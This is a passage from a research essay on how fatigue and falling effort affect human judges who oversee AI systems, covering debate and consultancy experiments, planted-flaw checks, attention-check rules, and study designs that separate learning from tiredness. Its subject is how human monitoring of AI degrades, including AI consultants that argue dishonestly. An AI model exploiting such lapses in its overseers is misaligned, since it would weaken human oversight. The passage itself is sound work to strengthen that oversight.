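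Most importantly for fatigue, the labels do not include the times of the mistakes, so we cannot tell whether a judge missed an argument through carelessness at nine in the morning or exhaustion in her sixth hour. Even with the times, nine cases would be too few to tell us much. Chance alone would put six or more of the nine in the second half of a judge's sitting about one time in four, so finding six there would be weak evidence of fatigue.

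Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of 161 mistakes and attributed 25% of those in debates and 11% of those in consultancies to inattention. The corresponding figures from Michael and colleagues, with human experts, were 38% and 20%. One possible explanation is that debates are harder to concentrate on.

Inattention accounts for a larger share of judges' mistakes in debates than in consultancies, mainly because judges make more mistakes of other kinds in consultancies, such as failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The difference nearly disappears when inattentive mistakes are counted as a share of all verdicts. In the earlier experiment, judges made them in about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies. In the later one, the rates were about 3% and 2%.

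Judges probably lapsed more often than this. A judge who misses the main argument and guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and nobody checks correct verdicts for signs of inattention. If inattentive judges simply guessed, the true rates would be about twice as high.

In one transcript, a judge had a lapse of this kind, complaining that a debater's evidence never mentioned the weapons in the question, although it did. In the next round the judge apologised, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and went on to give 99% to the correct answer. The lapse did not count as a mistake because the judge had a chance to recover from it.

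The apology also shows that a single debate could run from one week into the next. Participants took their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers set aside weekly times for them to work together. The number of debates someone had judged is therefore a poor measure of how long she had been working when she gave a particular verdict.

A trend in accuracy over the six months would also be hard to interpret. People joined and left as their availability changed, and some worked much faster than others. The researchers introduced consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. They also held regular meetings to go over debates that had gone wrong, so judges got advice as well as practice. A fall in accuracy from spring to summer could come from new people or new tasks, and the advice could hide a real decline.

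### Three months of paid judging

Khan and colleagues had judges work in conditions closer to a regular job. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges practised on 24 questions and saw the right answers. In the second week, they answered 24 more without feedback. The researchers then kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and gave better explanations.

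Starting in November 2023, those 21 judges worked through seven batches of questions while the researchers refined the experiment, and then took part in the main test. They gave 3,315 verdicts in total, or about 158 each. Across all their experiments, the researchers collected 6,476 judgments in more than a thousand hours of work, which suggests that each took nine minutes or a little more. At that rate, the 47 cases in the main test would have taken a judge about seven hours, and judges had four weeks to finish them.

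Accuracy in debates that judges only read, without asking questions, stayed between 86% and 92% across batches. If judges had steadily lost interest, accuracy should have fallen. But the researchers kept changing the AI models, prompts and argument lengths, and each batch had new questions. Better debaters could have made up for less careful judges. The steady figures make a collapse in effort unlikely but do not rule out a modest decline.

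Few judges seem to have dropped out of the main test. Twenty-one people with 47 questions each would have given 987 verdicts, and the researchers received 953. The small loss is reassuring because if the most tired judges had left, the rest would have made the group look more alert than it was. The earlier selection matters more, because by removing people who wrote poor explanations, the researchers had probably already removed many of those likely to stop trying.

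These judges had fewer ways to save effort openly. Every debate ran for three rounds, so nobody could end one early, and each verdict needed a written explanation. A judge who had lost interest could still skim the transcript, or ask fewer questions in the versions that allowed questions. Each extra round in those versions meant waiting 30 to 60 seconds for the AI to reply.

Sixteen of the 21 judges answered a survey partway through. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and three found them equally easy. Seven said more than three rounds would be useful. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

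This suggests that the judges were still willing to read. However, they were describing their own diligence to the people who paid them, and the five who did not reply may have been the least engaged. The judges also answered the survey after the fourth batch, before the main test began. The published highlights cover how difficult the task was and how judges reached their decisions, but not whether they felt tired.

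### Sixteen hours of checking

The main study in *Confirmation bias* required the most work per case. For each of 48 questions, a freelancer gave an initial probability, read the AI's answer, revised the probability and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final one. The research took each person about 16 hours in total, spread over several weeks. For half the participants, the same AI also suggested a list of questions to look into.

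The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. After their research, participants were right on 73% with the AI's research questions and 74% without them.

Participants' confidence in the AI's answer rose as they researched it, even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. When they found nothing that contradicted the AI, they tended to treat this as support. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That person had tried to check the answer but lacked the knowledge to do so. Someone who had barely looked could give a similar verdict, so accepting a wrong answer is weak evidence of low effort on questions this hard.

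Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Suppose a fresh judge accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and rejects 25% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 74%.

If the judge later gives up and accepts every AI answer, her accuracy rises to 75%. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that she had improved slightly, even though she had stopped checking the answers. Any loss of scrutiny would show up only in her judgments on the 12 questions that the AI got wrong.

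Time spent is also hard to use as a measure of effort. In the first wave of their experiment, Recchia and colleagues told participants who reached a conclusion early to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking other claims in the AI's answer, but a tired participant could seem to comply by letting the time run out. In the second wave, participants could stop once they were sure, so shorter times might reflect tiredness or just easier questions.

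Participants earned $17.50 per question, so finishing in ten minutes instead of twenty would double their hourly rate. The researchers required screen recordings, which made it harder to rush undetected. In the second wave, they added a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. But if 20 minutes of research raised a participant's chance of being right from 75% to 80%, it would add only 75 cents to the expected bonus, compared with accepting the AI's answer immediately.

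Sixty-seven of the 70 people recruited for the first wave finished it. They had already completed a small version of the task, and the researchers had found them prompt, committed and cooperative, so they may have been unusually persistent. At least one participant passed the work to someone else, so in that entry the answer to question 40 may have come from a fresher judge than the answer to question 10.

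An earlier experiment by the same team was much shorter. It gave 192 people four questions each, at about seven minutes per question, and let them talk to an AI before answering. The researchers excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question, which is a reasonable way to get usable data but removes the people who tried least.

Telling half of this group about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Participants would earn the bonus if the same AI did much better on similar questions when it imitated their way of questioning it, and nobody earned it. The bonus was so unlikely that this result is weak evidence about whether people would work harder for a prize they could reasonably expect to win.

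Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Presumably people asked little when they already knew the answer and kept asking when they didn't. On questions about long stories, where prior knowledge didn't help, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

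### Could the existing data show a change?

Recchia and colleagues gave each participant the 48 questions in a random order, so the later questions were no harder on average than the earlier ones. They do not report how often judges rejected the AI's wrong answers in the first 24 questions compared with the last 24. However, they released their code and data, so somebody else could make this comparison if the files preserve the order.

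There would be enough data to detect a fairly small change. With 12 wrong answers and 106 participants, there are about 1,270 verdicts on wrong answers, or about 635 in each half. If judges rejected about a quarter of the wrong answers at first, a change of around seven percentage points would probably be visible. This estimate is rough because it treats the verdicts as independent, although they concern the same 12 questions.

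The comparison would measure change over weeks. Question number is a poor measure of tiredness within a session, because someone might have answered question 29 at the end of a long Monday and question 30 first thing on Tuesday. To measure that tiredness, a researcher would need to know when each person worked. Fewer rejections in the second half could reflect drift, growing trust in the AI or a wish to finish, and more rejections could mean that people had learned to find better sources.

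Khan and colleagues also randomised the order of questions within each batch. Their judges did not see the correct answers after training, which limits learning from feedback. Comparing early and late verdicts in their main test would therefore be somewhat easier to interpret, though separate sittings would cause the same difficulty.

### Experiments that avoid long sessions

Carro and colleagues avoided these complications by giving each person a single debate. They limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to keep judges' attention. Most people can read the resulting 600 words in about three minutes. The limit was sensible, but they did not compare it with longer turns, so the experiment cannot show whether judges would have stopped paying attention to a longer debate.

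Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% before reading to 58% afterwards, while consultancy did not improve it. The judges were all newcomers, so this result does not show whether the benefit would last over many debates.

Judges can also seem to make little effort from the start. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who could not program judged arguments about what some code would output. All five had worked on the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Each judged four cases per pilot and had a search engine to check claims, but on average they made only one or two searches and opened less than one web page per case.

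With so few cases, fatigue is unlikely to explain why the judges searched so little. Several of their searches contained only a variable name from the code, which is useless as a search term because programmers choose such names arbitrarily. The judges did not know enough to search well, and they may have concluded that searching was pointless. They kept asking the AI questions, though, for five to eight turns on average.

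### No direct test of session length

None of these experiments assigned judges to different session lengths or break schedules, so they provide no direct estimate of how much worse a judge of AI arguments gets after two hours or how much a rest would help. The closest evidence is still Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, but those testers were approving an agent's requests, not weighing arguments.

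The flexible schedules make the gap harder to fill from existing records. Judges in the longer experiments could usually choose when to work, so a tired judge could stop and continue the next day, and the verdicts she would have given while tired were never recorded. Those who did work for hours at a stretch may have been the people who tire least, so their late verdicts could look fine even if most judges would have struggled. Joan can't stop when she is tired, because she has to finish twelve debates by twenty past four.

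## How can a study tell that a judge's effort is falling?

Researchers can log how long Joan spends on each transcript, which sources she opens and what she writes about her verdicts. Any of these might decline because she is trying less, but they can also decline for other reasons. Most of them are only loosely related to whether her verdicts are right.

### Reading time

Researchers can compare debates of different lengths by dividing the time Joan spends on each transcript by its word count. Six minutes on 900 words is 400 milliseconds a word. They should compare her pace with her own pace on other transcripts, because people read at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators rated pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very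 fast annotator, partly because that person was a professional reader. Removing this annotator changed the overall results by less than two percentage points, which shows that one person had little influence on the average but doesn't show that the ratings were careful.

The time a judge spends on each item is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04. When the researchers divided people into quarters by time and adjusted for differences such as age and attitude to AI, slower people were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. They may have sped up because they had learned the task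 or were making less effort, or the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have taken longer to check.

Slow reading can also mean that a case is hard. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), even people who passed every attention check were less accurate on trials that took them longer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether review time still rises with the complexity of the work. A judge who has learned to read efficiently should still slow down for a difficult debate, while one who has stopped caring may not.

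### Evidence opened and rounds requested

Researchers can also measure how much of the material a judge looks at. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people compare pairs of AI answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where they pointed the mouse. Three people judged each pair. Those who agreed had looked at 58% of the words and those who disagreed at 57%. Skipping text therefore seemed to do little harm, but agreement is only a rough substitute for accuracy, and it was low in this study.

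People mostly skipped the ends of answers, especially of the answer they went on to reject. That may be sensible when one answer is plainly worse from the start. But in a debate, the decisive quotation may come in the last paragraph, so skipping the end could do more harm to Joan's judgments. Rereading is also an ambiguous sign of effort. People who reread something agreed with one another more often, but people who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less, probably because they were undecided.

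A benchmark from careful judges would make these counts easier to interpret. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites research in which comparing workers' behaviour with that of trained judges almost doubled accuracy in some tasks. For debates, researchers could record which quotations experienced judges open before deciding and measure how much Joan's choices differ from theirs.

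The number of rounds a judge requests depends on how sure she already is, so a fairer measure is how often she asks for another round at a given level of confidence. If, over several afternoons, she does so in 80% of early debates where she is about 70% confident, but in only 30% of late ones, she has become less willing to continue. That could be good judgement if she has learned that further rounds rarely help. Michael and colleagues found that further rounds gave judges almost no information in debates between AI models. Published tests are hard to find both for this measure and for Mitchell and colleagues' related proposal to track whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise.

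### Verdicts, reasons and probabilities

As with the Setswana labels, chance alone can produce long runs of identical verdicts. If the correct side is assigned at random and Joan judges all twelve debates correctly, she will still pick the same side five or more times in a row on about 27% of afternoons. Runs are more useful for catching someone who gives the same answer to everything.

Statistical programs that look for subtler patterns do only modestly well. In *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026), one of the better results came from a survey that defined inattention strictly. Given one attentive and one inattentive person, the program would pick out the inattentive one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

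Written reasons are harder to fake, at least without help. Joan cannot easily explain which quotation persuaded her if she hasn't read any, so researchers should count the specific claims she cites rather than the words she writes. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) kept eight people despite their failing an attention check, because their written answers were substantive. It recorded the failure as a variable in the analysis. But a chatbot can also write a substantive answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) banned AI help, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of an item.

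Asking for reasons can change the verdicts too. Beck and colleagues made half of their participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Joan should therefore have to explain every verdict, so that accepting an answer is no less work than disputing it.

Researchers can also check her stated probabilities by grouping the debates in which she was about 90% sure and counting how often she was right. If the share falls well below 90%, she has become overconfident, perhaps because she is deciding on less evidence. A low share in a small sample could be chance, though. A judge whose true accuracy is still 90% will get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time.

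Good calibration doesn't prove effort either. If each side is equally likely to be right, a judge who answers 50% to every debate is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. Her average score, before the deduction for extra rounds, is lowered by both this kind of guessing and overconfidence, but it can also fall because the debates have become harder.

### Asking judges how tired they are

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Researchers usually convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and average the six, sometimes giving more weight to those the person considers most important. The result measures workload, so a difficult debate can raise it even when Joan is fresh. The Rating of Fatigue scale is shorter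 and measures tiredness more directly. People give one number from 0 (not tired at all) to 10 (complete exhaustion).

Both scores can rise without any loss of performance. In *Performance and Physiological Predictors of Cognitive Fatigue during a Sustained Visual Search*, 13 people did four fifteen-minute sessions of a simulated ship navigation task. Their scores on both scales rose, but they responded faster and made no more errors. The researchers suspect that learning hid the effects of fatigue.

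Tired people can also slow down to protect their accuracy. Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, gave 17 controllers a three-minute reaction test before, during and after their shifts. The controllers became sleepier and slower, but they rarely missed a signal, and their misses did not reliably increase by the end. The test was much simpler than their job, so they may have found it easy to compensate.

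A tiredness rating is still worth collecting, because it takes a few seconds and is the judge's own report of how she feels. It should come after a verdict, so that it doesn't prompt the judge to think about her tiredness while she reads. Judges may understate their tiredness, particularly to an employer.

### Why agreement with the AI misleads

As with the code reviews, rising agreement could mean that the AI has improved or that Joan is checking less. In the invented example below, she agrees with 73% of an AI's answers at first and 83% later.

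| | AI answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall agreement | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 75% | 90% | 20% | 73% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the AI has improved | 90% | 90% | 20% | 83% | 2.1 |
| Later, if Joan needs more evidence to report a flaw | 75% | 97% | 40% | 83% | 2.1 |
| Later, if Joan is worse at spotting flaws | 75% | 90% | 62% | 83% | 1.0 |

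The agreement rate is the same in all three later cases. Only the separate acceptance rates show that Joan's judgement hasn't changed in the first, that she has become more reluctant to object in the second, and that she has lost much of her ability to tell correct from incorrect in the third. Overall accuracy would not reveal the change in the second case either, because it stays at 88%.

Beck and colleagues report both accepting wrong suggestions (undercorrection) and rejecting right ones (overcorrection), each as a share of the chances a person had to make that mistake. The people who had to supply a corrected figure accepted more wrong suggestions, but their accuracy was higher (68%, compared with 66% for the others) because they rejected fewer right ones.

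Even the acceptance rate for wrong answers can mislead, because it also depends on how subtle the errors are. Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category and 31% of those that broke a rule about what to count. If the later errors in a session happen to be subtler, a judge will accept more of them even if her effort hasn't fallen. People who were favourable to AI also accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, so a rise in a judge's rate during the session is more informative about her effort than a high rate, which may reflect her opinion of AI.

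### Planted items

In real oversight, nobody may know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so researchers need planted items such as Anthropic's dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using them in routine oversight and giving judges who miss one a break, a different task or retraining.

How many to plant depends on the purpose. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied numerical estimates from workers who each had a constant bias, such as always guessing prices too high. If each worker answers ℓ items and k of them are planted, the squared error in the combined estimates is proportional to

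(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

Adding planted items measures each worker's bias more accurately but leaves fewer answers to the real questions. The best number is roughly the square root of the total number of items a worker answers, so six or seven of a worker's 48 items should be planted. Researchers need fewer if they also use workers' agreement with one another to estimate the bias.

Detecting a change within a session takes many more planted flaws. If Joan catches 90% of them in the first half and 70% in the second, researchers would need about 60 in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, but she judges only twelve debates in an afternoon. Thirty judges with two planted flaws in each half would supply the same number, but the result would describe the group and not Joan. Airports face a similar difficulty when they test staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.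 *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling each person's results, using a large and representative set of images, and allowing for how hard each image is.

Many studies use attention checks that are too easy to reveal much. A common type is an instruction to select a particular answer, which tests only whether the judge read it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one annotator passed such checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions about each comment, with an average kappa of 0.13. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared such instructions with ordinary-looking pairs of AI answers in which one was clearly better. Among 90 annotators, the pairs separated accurate people from inaccurate ones more sharply than the instructions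 did.

They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred items, each with an answer that is certain and the same format as the real work. They found candidates by picking the pairs that a reward model scored most decisively. This is quick, but it may favour pairs so lopsided that a judge can get them right at a glance. The best items for measuring effort are ones that fresh judges nearly always get right if they read everything, but often get wrong if they skim. A quotation with the word "not" removed, placed near the end of a debater's last speech, might work. A flaw that takes specialist knowledge to spot would not, because an attentive judge could miss it too.

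A study can compare how well judges do on equally difficult items early and late in the session. The simplest way to balance difficulty is to randomise which judges see a given item early. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) describes a study that instead put five videos of known quality in the first half of each task and five repeats in the second. This is enough to catch unreliable raters, but it can't show whether someone got worse, because the first half tests accuracy and the second tests consistency. Some test items should also have no flaws, because otherwise a judge who objects to everything will pass.

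Judges can learn to recognise planted items. According to Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers flag planted items from small pools because the same ones keep coming up. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that workers can identify these items collectively and save their attention for them. A judge who does this will look alert to the researchers while neglecting the rest. Using fresh planted items for each batch and keeping judges from discussing the items both reduce the risk.

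Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried marking the test items openly and telling workers how they had done. The workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, and of the standard methods tested, which included extra pay, only this one improved their work. But such feedback can keep people attentive, so a researcher who wants to know how judges decline without it should keep the test items hidden and withhold the results until the end. She can still tell judges at the start that some cases are tests.

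Even hidden test items can change how a judge works, because they make flaws more common. If 1% of an AI's answers are flawed and researchers plant five flawed ones in every hundred, the judge sees flaws about six times as often as usual. People tend to need stronger evidence before reporting something when it is rare, so she will probably catch a larger share of the flaws in the test than in ordinary work.

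### Who a pass mark removes

Researchers often use planted items to decide whose answers to discard. Suppose they remove any judge who fails at least two of five. If a judge passes each item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that she is removed is

1 − p⁵ − 5p⁴(1 − p).

The chance of being flagged is about 8% for a careful judge who passes 90% of items and 47% for a careless one who passes 70%, so the rule misses more than half of the careless judges. Other rules give a different balance between flagging careful judges and missing careless ones.

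| Rule | Careful judges removed (pass 90% of items) | Careless judges removed (pass 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail any of five | 41% | 83% |
| Fail two of five | 8% | 47% |
| Fail two of three | 3% | 22% |
| Fail five of twenty | 4% | 76% |

Published rules vary as widely. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* used a threshold of two failures out of three in each set of 30 posts, while *Beyond Labels* (2026) dropped anyone who missed a single item with a known answer. A strict rule is reasonable when the items are so easy that careful people almost never fail, but then careless people will often pass too. Using more items is the only change in the table that removes fewer careful judges and more careless ones.

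The rule also doesn't account for when the failures happen. A judge who has a 90% chance of passing each early item, but only a 50% chance on each of the last two, has a 39% chance of removal. The rule keeps or discards all of her verdicts, so the researchers can't keep the good early ones without the poor late ones.

Researchers may not need to remove people who fail attention checks. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) examined a survey experiment with four attention checks. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each check, but the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many people passed one and failed another. Keeping only those who pass can bias a study's results. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough to estimate how many people were attentive without deciding which people were.

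The simplest version of the method has seven unknowns: the share of people who are attentive, and the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people on each of the three checks. Three checks produce eight patterns of passes and failures. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent figures from which to estimate the unknowns. The method assumes that within each group, passing one check doesn't make a person more or less likely to pass another. That assumption would fail if a person was alert for one check and exhausted for the next two, so a study of fatigue would need three checks in each part of the session.

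### Live monitoring and body sensors

A study can record clicks and times in the background and analyse them afterwards. Live monitoring is worthwhile only if someone will act on it, for instance by giving a judge a break after she misses a planted flaw. Such breaks make sense when her verdicts protect people from a faulty AI, but in an experiment on fatigue they would interrupt the decline that the researchers are trying to measure.

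Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to assess performance. They also point out that people adjust to whatever an organisation measures. If Joan knows that fast reading will count against her, she can leave the transcript open while she looks at her phone.

The case for physiological sensors is even weaker. In the ship navigation experiment, heart rate and blood pressure did not change as people grew more tired. The only physical measure that changed was the nearest point on which both eyes could converge, and this result needs repeating because there were only 13 participants. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) found that heart rate, skin and eye measures helped predict vigilance in healthcare tasks, but that prediction was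 best when they were combined with facts such as how people had slept. In a driving simulator, continuous records of how people drove were an effective substitute for body sensors.

Joan's clicks and reading times are the nearest equivalent, and they cost almost nothing to collect. Eye tracking might still be worth the cost in a small laboratory study, because it can show whether a judge who missed a flaw skipped the sentence or read it and thought it was sound. De Langis and colleagues' blurred screen is cheaper, gives similar information and works remotely. But some people complained that it slowed them down, and making the text harder to read could tire judges sooner.

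## How can a study separate learning from fatigue?

If a judge catches fewer planted flaws at four o'clock than at one, the drop doesn't measure how much fatigue lowered her performance, because she was also gaining practice all afternoon. The ship navigation experiment, *Performance and Physiological Predictors of Cognitive Fatigue*, may have had this problem.

### One trend, two causes

Suppose Joan judges 40 short cases without a break, starting at 70% accuracy. Each case adds 0.2 percentage points of skill, and each case since her last break costs her 0.3 points through tiredness. After n cases her accuracy is

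70 + 0.2n − 0.3n = 70 − 0.1n,

which is 66% after 40 cases. A judge who learned nothing and lost 0.1 points per case would produce exactly the same line, and so would one who gained 0.5 and lost 0.6. Collecting more cases would measure the decline more precisely but would not reveal what it consists of.

Rest can separate learning from fatigue because it reduces tiredness but not skill. If Joan rests until she has fully recovered, she scores 78%, eight points higher than when she started. If a shorter break removes only half of her tiredness, she scores 72%, and a researcher who assumed she had fully recovered would conclude that she had learned very little.

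| | Skill gained | Lost to tiredness | Share of tiredness lifted by the break | Accuracy before the break | Accuracy after the break | Accuracy after a full rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan learned a lot and is half rested | 8 points | 12 points | Half | 66% | 72% | 78% |
| Joan learned little and is fully rested | 2 points | 6 points | All | 66% | 72% | 72% |

A study with one break length would find 66% before the break and 72% after it in both cases, so it could not separate skill from incomplete recovery.

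A second stretch of 40 cases, followed by another break of the same length, would help in principle. Joan would fall to 68% in both versions, but after the break she would return at 77% in the first and 74% in the second, because she is more tired before the break in the first. However, this works only if skill grows steadily and every break removes the same share of tiredness, and a researcher has no reason to expect either.

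### Making sure the later cases aren't harder

This arithmetic is also valid only if the cases stay equally difficult. The easiest way to achieve that, on average, is to give each judge the cases in a different random order, so that every case comes early for some judges and late for others. This takes almost no extra work unless some cases have to stay together, such as several questions about one story.

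Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, used this approach with 15 million students who sat Brazil's college entrance exam. Different booklets contained the same questions in different orders. Students were 7.1 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly at the start of the day than at the end, a large difference given an average of only 34%.

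But each question's position varied only within its own subject, a block of 45 of the day's 90 questions, so Reyes's whole-day figure is extrapolated from a slope measured over shorter stretches. The exam also had a time limit, and some students may have been rushing at the end. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, gave Indian primary school pupils ample time on tests of 12 to 30 minutes, again with the questions in random order. The chance of a correct answer still fell by 12% from beginning to end.

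Random order removes differences in difficulty but doesn't separate the effects of learning and tiredness. If the students got better at the test as they went along, both studies underestimate how much tiredness hurt their performance.

With only a few judges, the hard cases can still fall at the end by chance. Researchers can guard against this by preparing two equally difficult sets of cases. Half the judges see set A at the start and set B at the end, and the other half see them in the reverse order. This takes more preparation, because other people have to judge the cases first to establish how difficult they are.

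English breast screening offers a natural version of the same design. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms, and in one part of a large trial they read each batch in opposite orders. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the trial's records, which covered 360 experts and over a million women. Over 200 consecutive cases, the experts' cancer detection rate stayed the same, but the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Recalls fell in both reading orders, so differences between the women can't explain the change.

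### Why researchers should choose the breaks

If judges decide when to rest, the timing of a break depends on their recent performance. *On Quitting* (Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman, 2017) studied records from more than 850,000 players of an online game and found that people tended to stop just after an unusually high score. An earlier analysis of the same data had seemed to show that rest helped, because players who spread their first ten games over more than a day scored higher than those who played all ten within a day.

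When Agarwal and his colleagues divided the games into sessions, most of this advantage disappeared. The last game of a session tends to have a high score, and someone who spreads ten games over several sessions has more of these last games among the ten. Joan's results could show the same misleading advantage if she liked to end sessions on a debate she had judged correctly.

Researchers can separate learning from fatigue by assigning breaks at random. If they randomly choose which judges rest after the fortieth case, some judges will start the next case rested and others tired, but all will have had the same amount of practice. Any reliable difference between the groups must then come from the break. Some judges will resent the interruption, however, and those who rest for twenty minutes also judge the next case twenty minutes later in the day. Researchers can match the two groups on cases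 completed or on clock time, but not on both.

The break may also do more than relieve tiredness. The mammogram readers became more accurate overall as they worked, because they raised fewer false alarms while finding as many cancers. After a break of at least 20 minutes, their recall rate rose most of the way back. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had found a similar pattern in seven readers, who recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

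A lasting skill would not disappear in 20 minutes, so the readers probably made a temporary adjustment during each session and lost it when they stopped. If Joan does the same, a break relieves her tiredness but also removes her adjustment. Suppose she recovers completely from the tiredness, but losing the adjustment lowers her accuracy by three points. She returns at 75% instead of 78%, which a researcher could mistake for incomplete recovery. Her next few cases would help to distinguish the two, because she should regain the adjustment as she works, while leftover tiredness would stay or get worse.

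### Testing everyone after the same rest

In short physical tasks, the effects of practice and tiredness can both appear within minutes. In *Daytime Sleep Enhances Consolidation of the Spatial but Not Motoric Representation*, people performing sequences of finger movements improved from one block to the next but slowed down within each block.

In *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn during pauses of a few seconds. Some researchers had concluded from similar experiments that they do, because people are faster just after a pause than just before it. In the new study, 85 people in a laboratory and 358 online practised the same five-key sequence for the same total time. One group rested for ten seconds before each ten seconds of practice, and the other practised for 30 seconds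 without stopping.

The group with rests did better during practice. Both groups then took the same 20-second test after a three-second countdown, and they did about equally well, both then and after a five-minute break. The rests had improved performance without adding any detectable skill.

In another experiment, some people typed sequences that never repeated, so they had no particular sequence to learn. They slowed down during each burst of typing and were faster again after each rest. People who typed a repeating sequence slowed down less, probably because learning partly offset the slowing. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of both the slowing and the learning.

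A version for judges would be hard to design, because a judge who faced debaters with new tactics every time would still learn about debates in general. The common test is easier to adapt. Researchers could give some judges breaks during the afternoon and others none, then test everyone the next morning. If the judges who had breaks did better in the afternoon but not the next morning, the breaks had relieved tiredness without improving skill.

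### Varying the length of the rest

Researchers can test whether a break was long enough by randomly assigning rests of different lengths. *Learning to Attend to Threat Accelerates and Enhances Memory Consolidation* used this design, with no rest, an hour or a day between two sessions. For Joan, suitable lengths might be five minutes, twenty minutes, an hour and a night. If judges do no better after a night than after an hour, an hour was probably enough for them to recover.

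If judges do better after a night's break, the result is less clear, since sleep may also strengthen what they have learned. People can also forget things overnight, which would make recovery look smaller. Each extra break length needs its own group of judges, or more sessions from the same ones.

A study with a single break length can be impossible to interpret. In *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, people were no faster or more accurate overall after a break than just before it. The break may have been too short, or they may not have been very tired.

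### Rested colleagues and assigned session lengths

To rule out the effect of time of day, researchers need to compare tired and rested people working at the same hour, as when the Swedish nurses' morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. For judges, they could assign start times at random. At four o'clock, Joan would be in her third hour and a colleague who started at half past three would be in his first.

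But Joan would also have had more practice that day. The extra practice mattered little for the nurses, who were already experienced, but it could matter a great deal for judges who are new to debates. Researchers can correct for it by having the late starters judge the same number of cases on an earlier day. This takes extra working hours and complicates the timetable.

Researchers can also assign session lengths, so that the people with the most stamina don't choose the longest sessions. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 students each sat tests lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The researchers balanced the order so that practice from earlier tests did not favour any length. Students felt more tired as the hours passed, but their average scores were higher on the longer tests.

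Stable performance in a longer test does not show that tiredness had no effect, because a longer test also gives people more practice, and those who expect a long day may pace themselves or try harder. Comparing groups assigned to different session lengths measures the combined effect of tiredness, practice, pacing and effort. Comparing the groups' first hours would reveal some of the pacing, because everyone is equally fresh then. The design is expensive because only the judges with the longest sessions provide evidence about the final hours.

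When people choose their own session lengths, researchers can at least compare sessions of similar length. Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues worried that quick readers who recalled few women might also work the longest sessions, which would make the average recall rate fall over a session even if no individual's rate changed. They repeated the analysis with a range of minimum session lengths and found the fall each time.

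A researcher who only wants to keep tiredness out of a study can keep sessions short. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* describes sessions with about half an hour of play, at least a week apart. Short sessions protect the main comparison but give no estimate of how tiredness would have affected the results.

### A model of the verdicts

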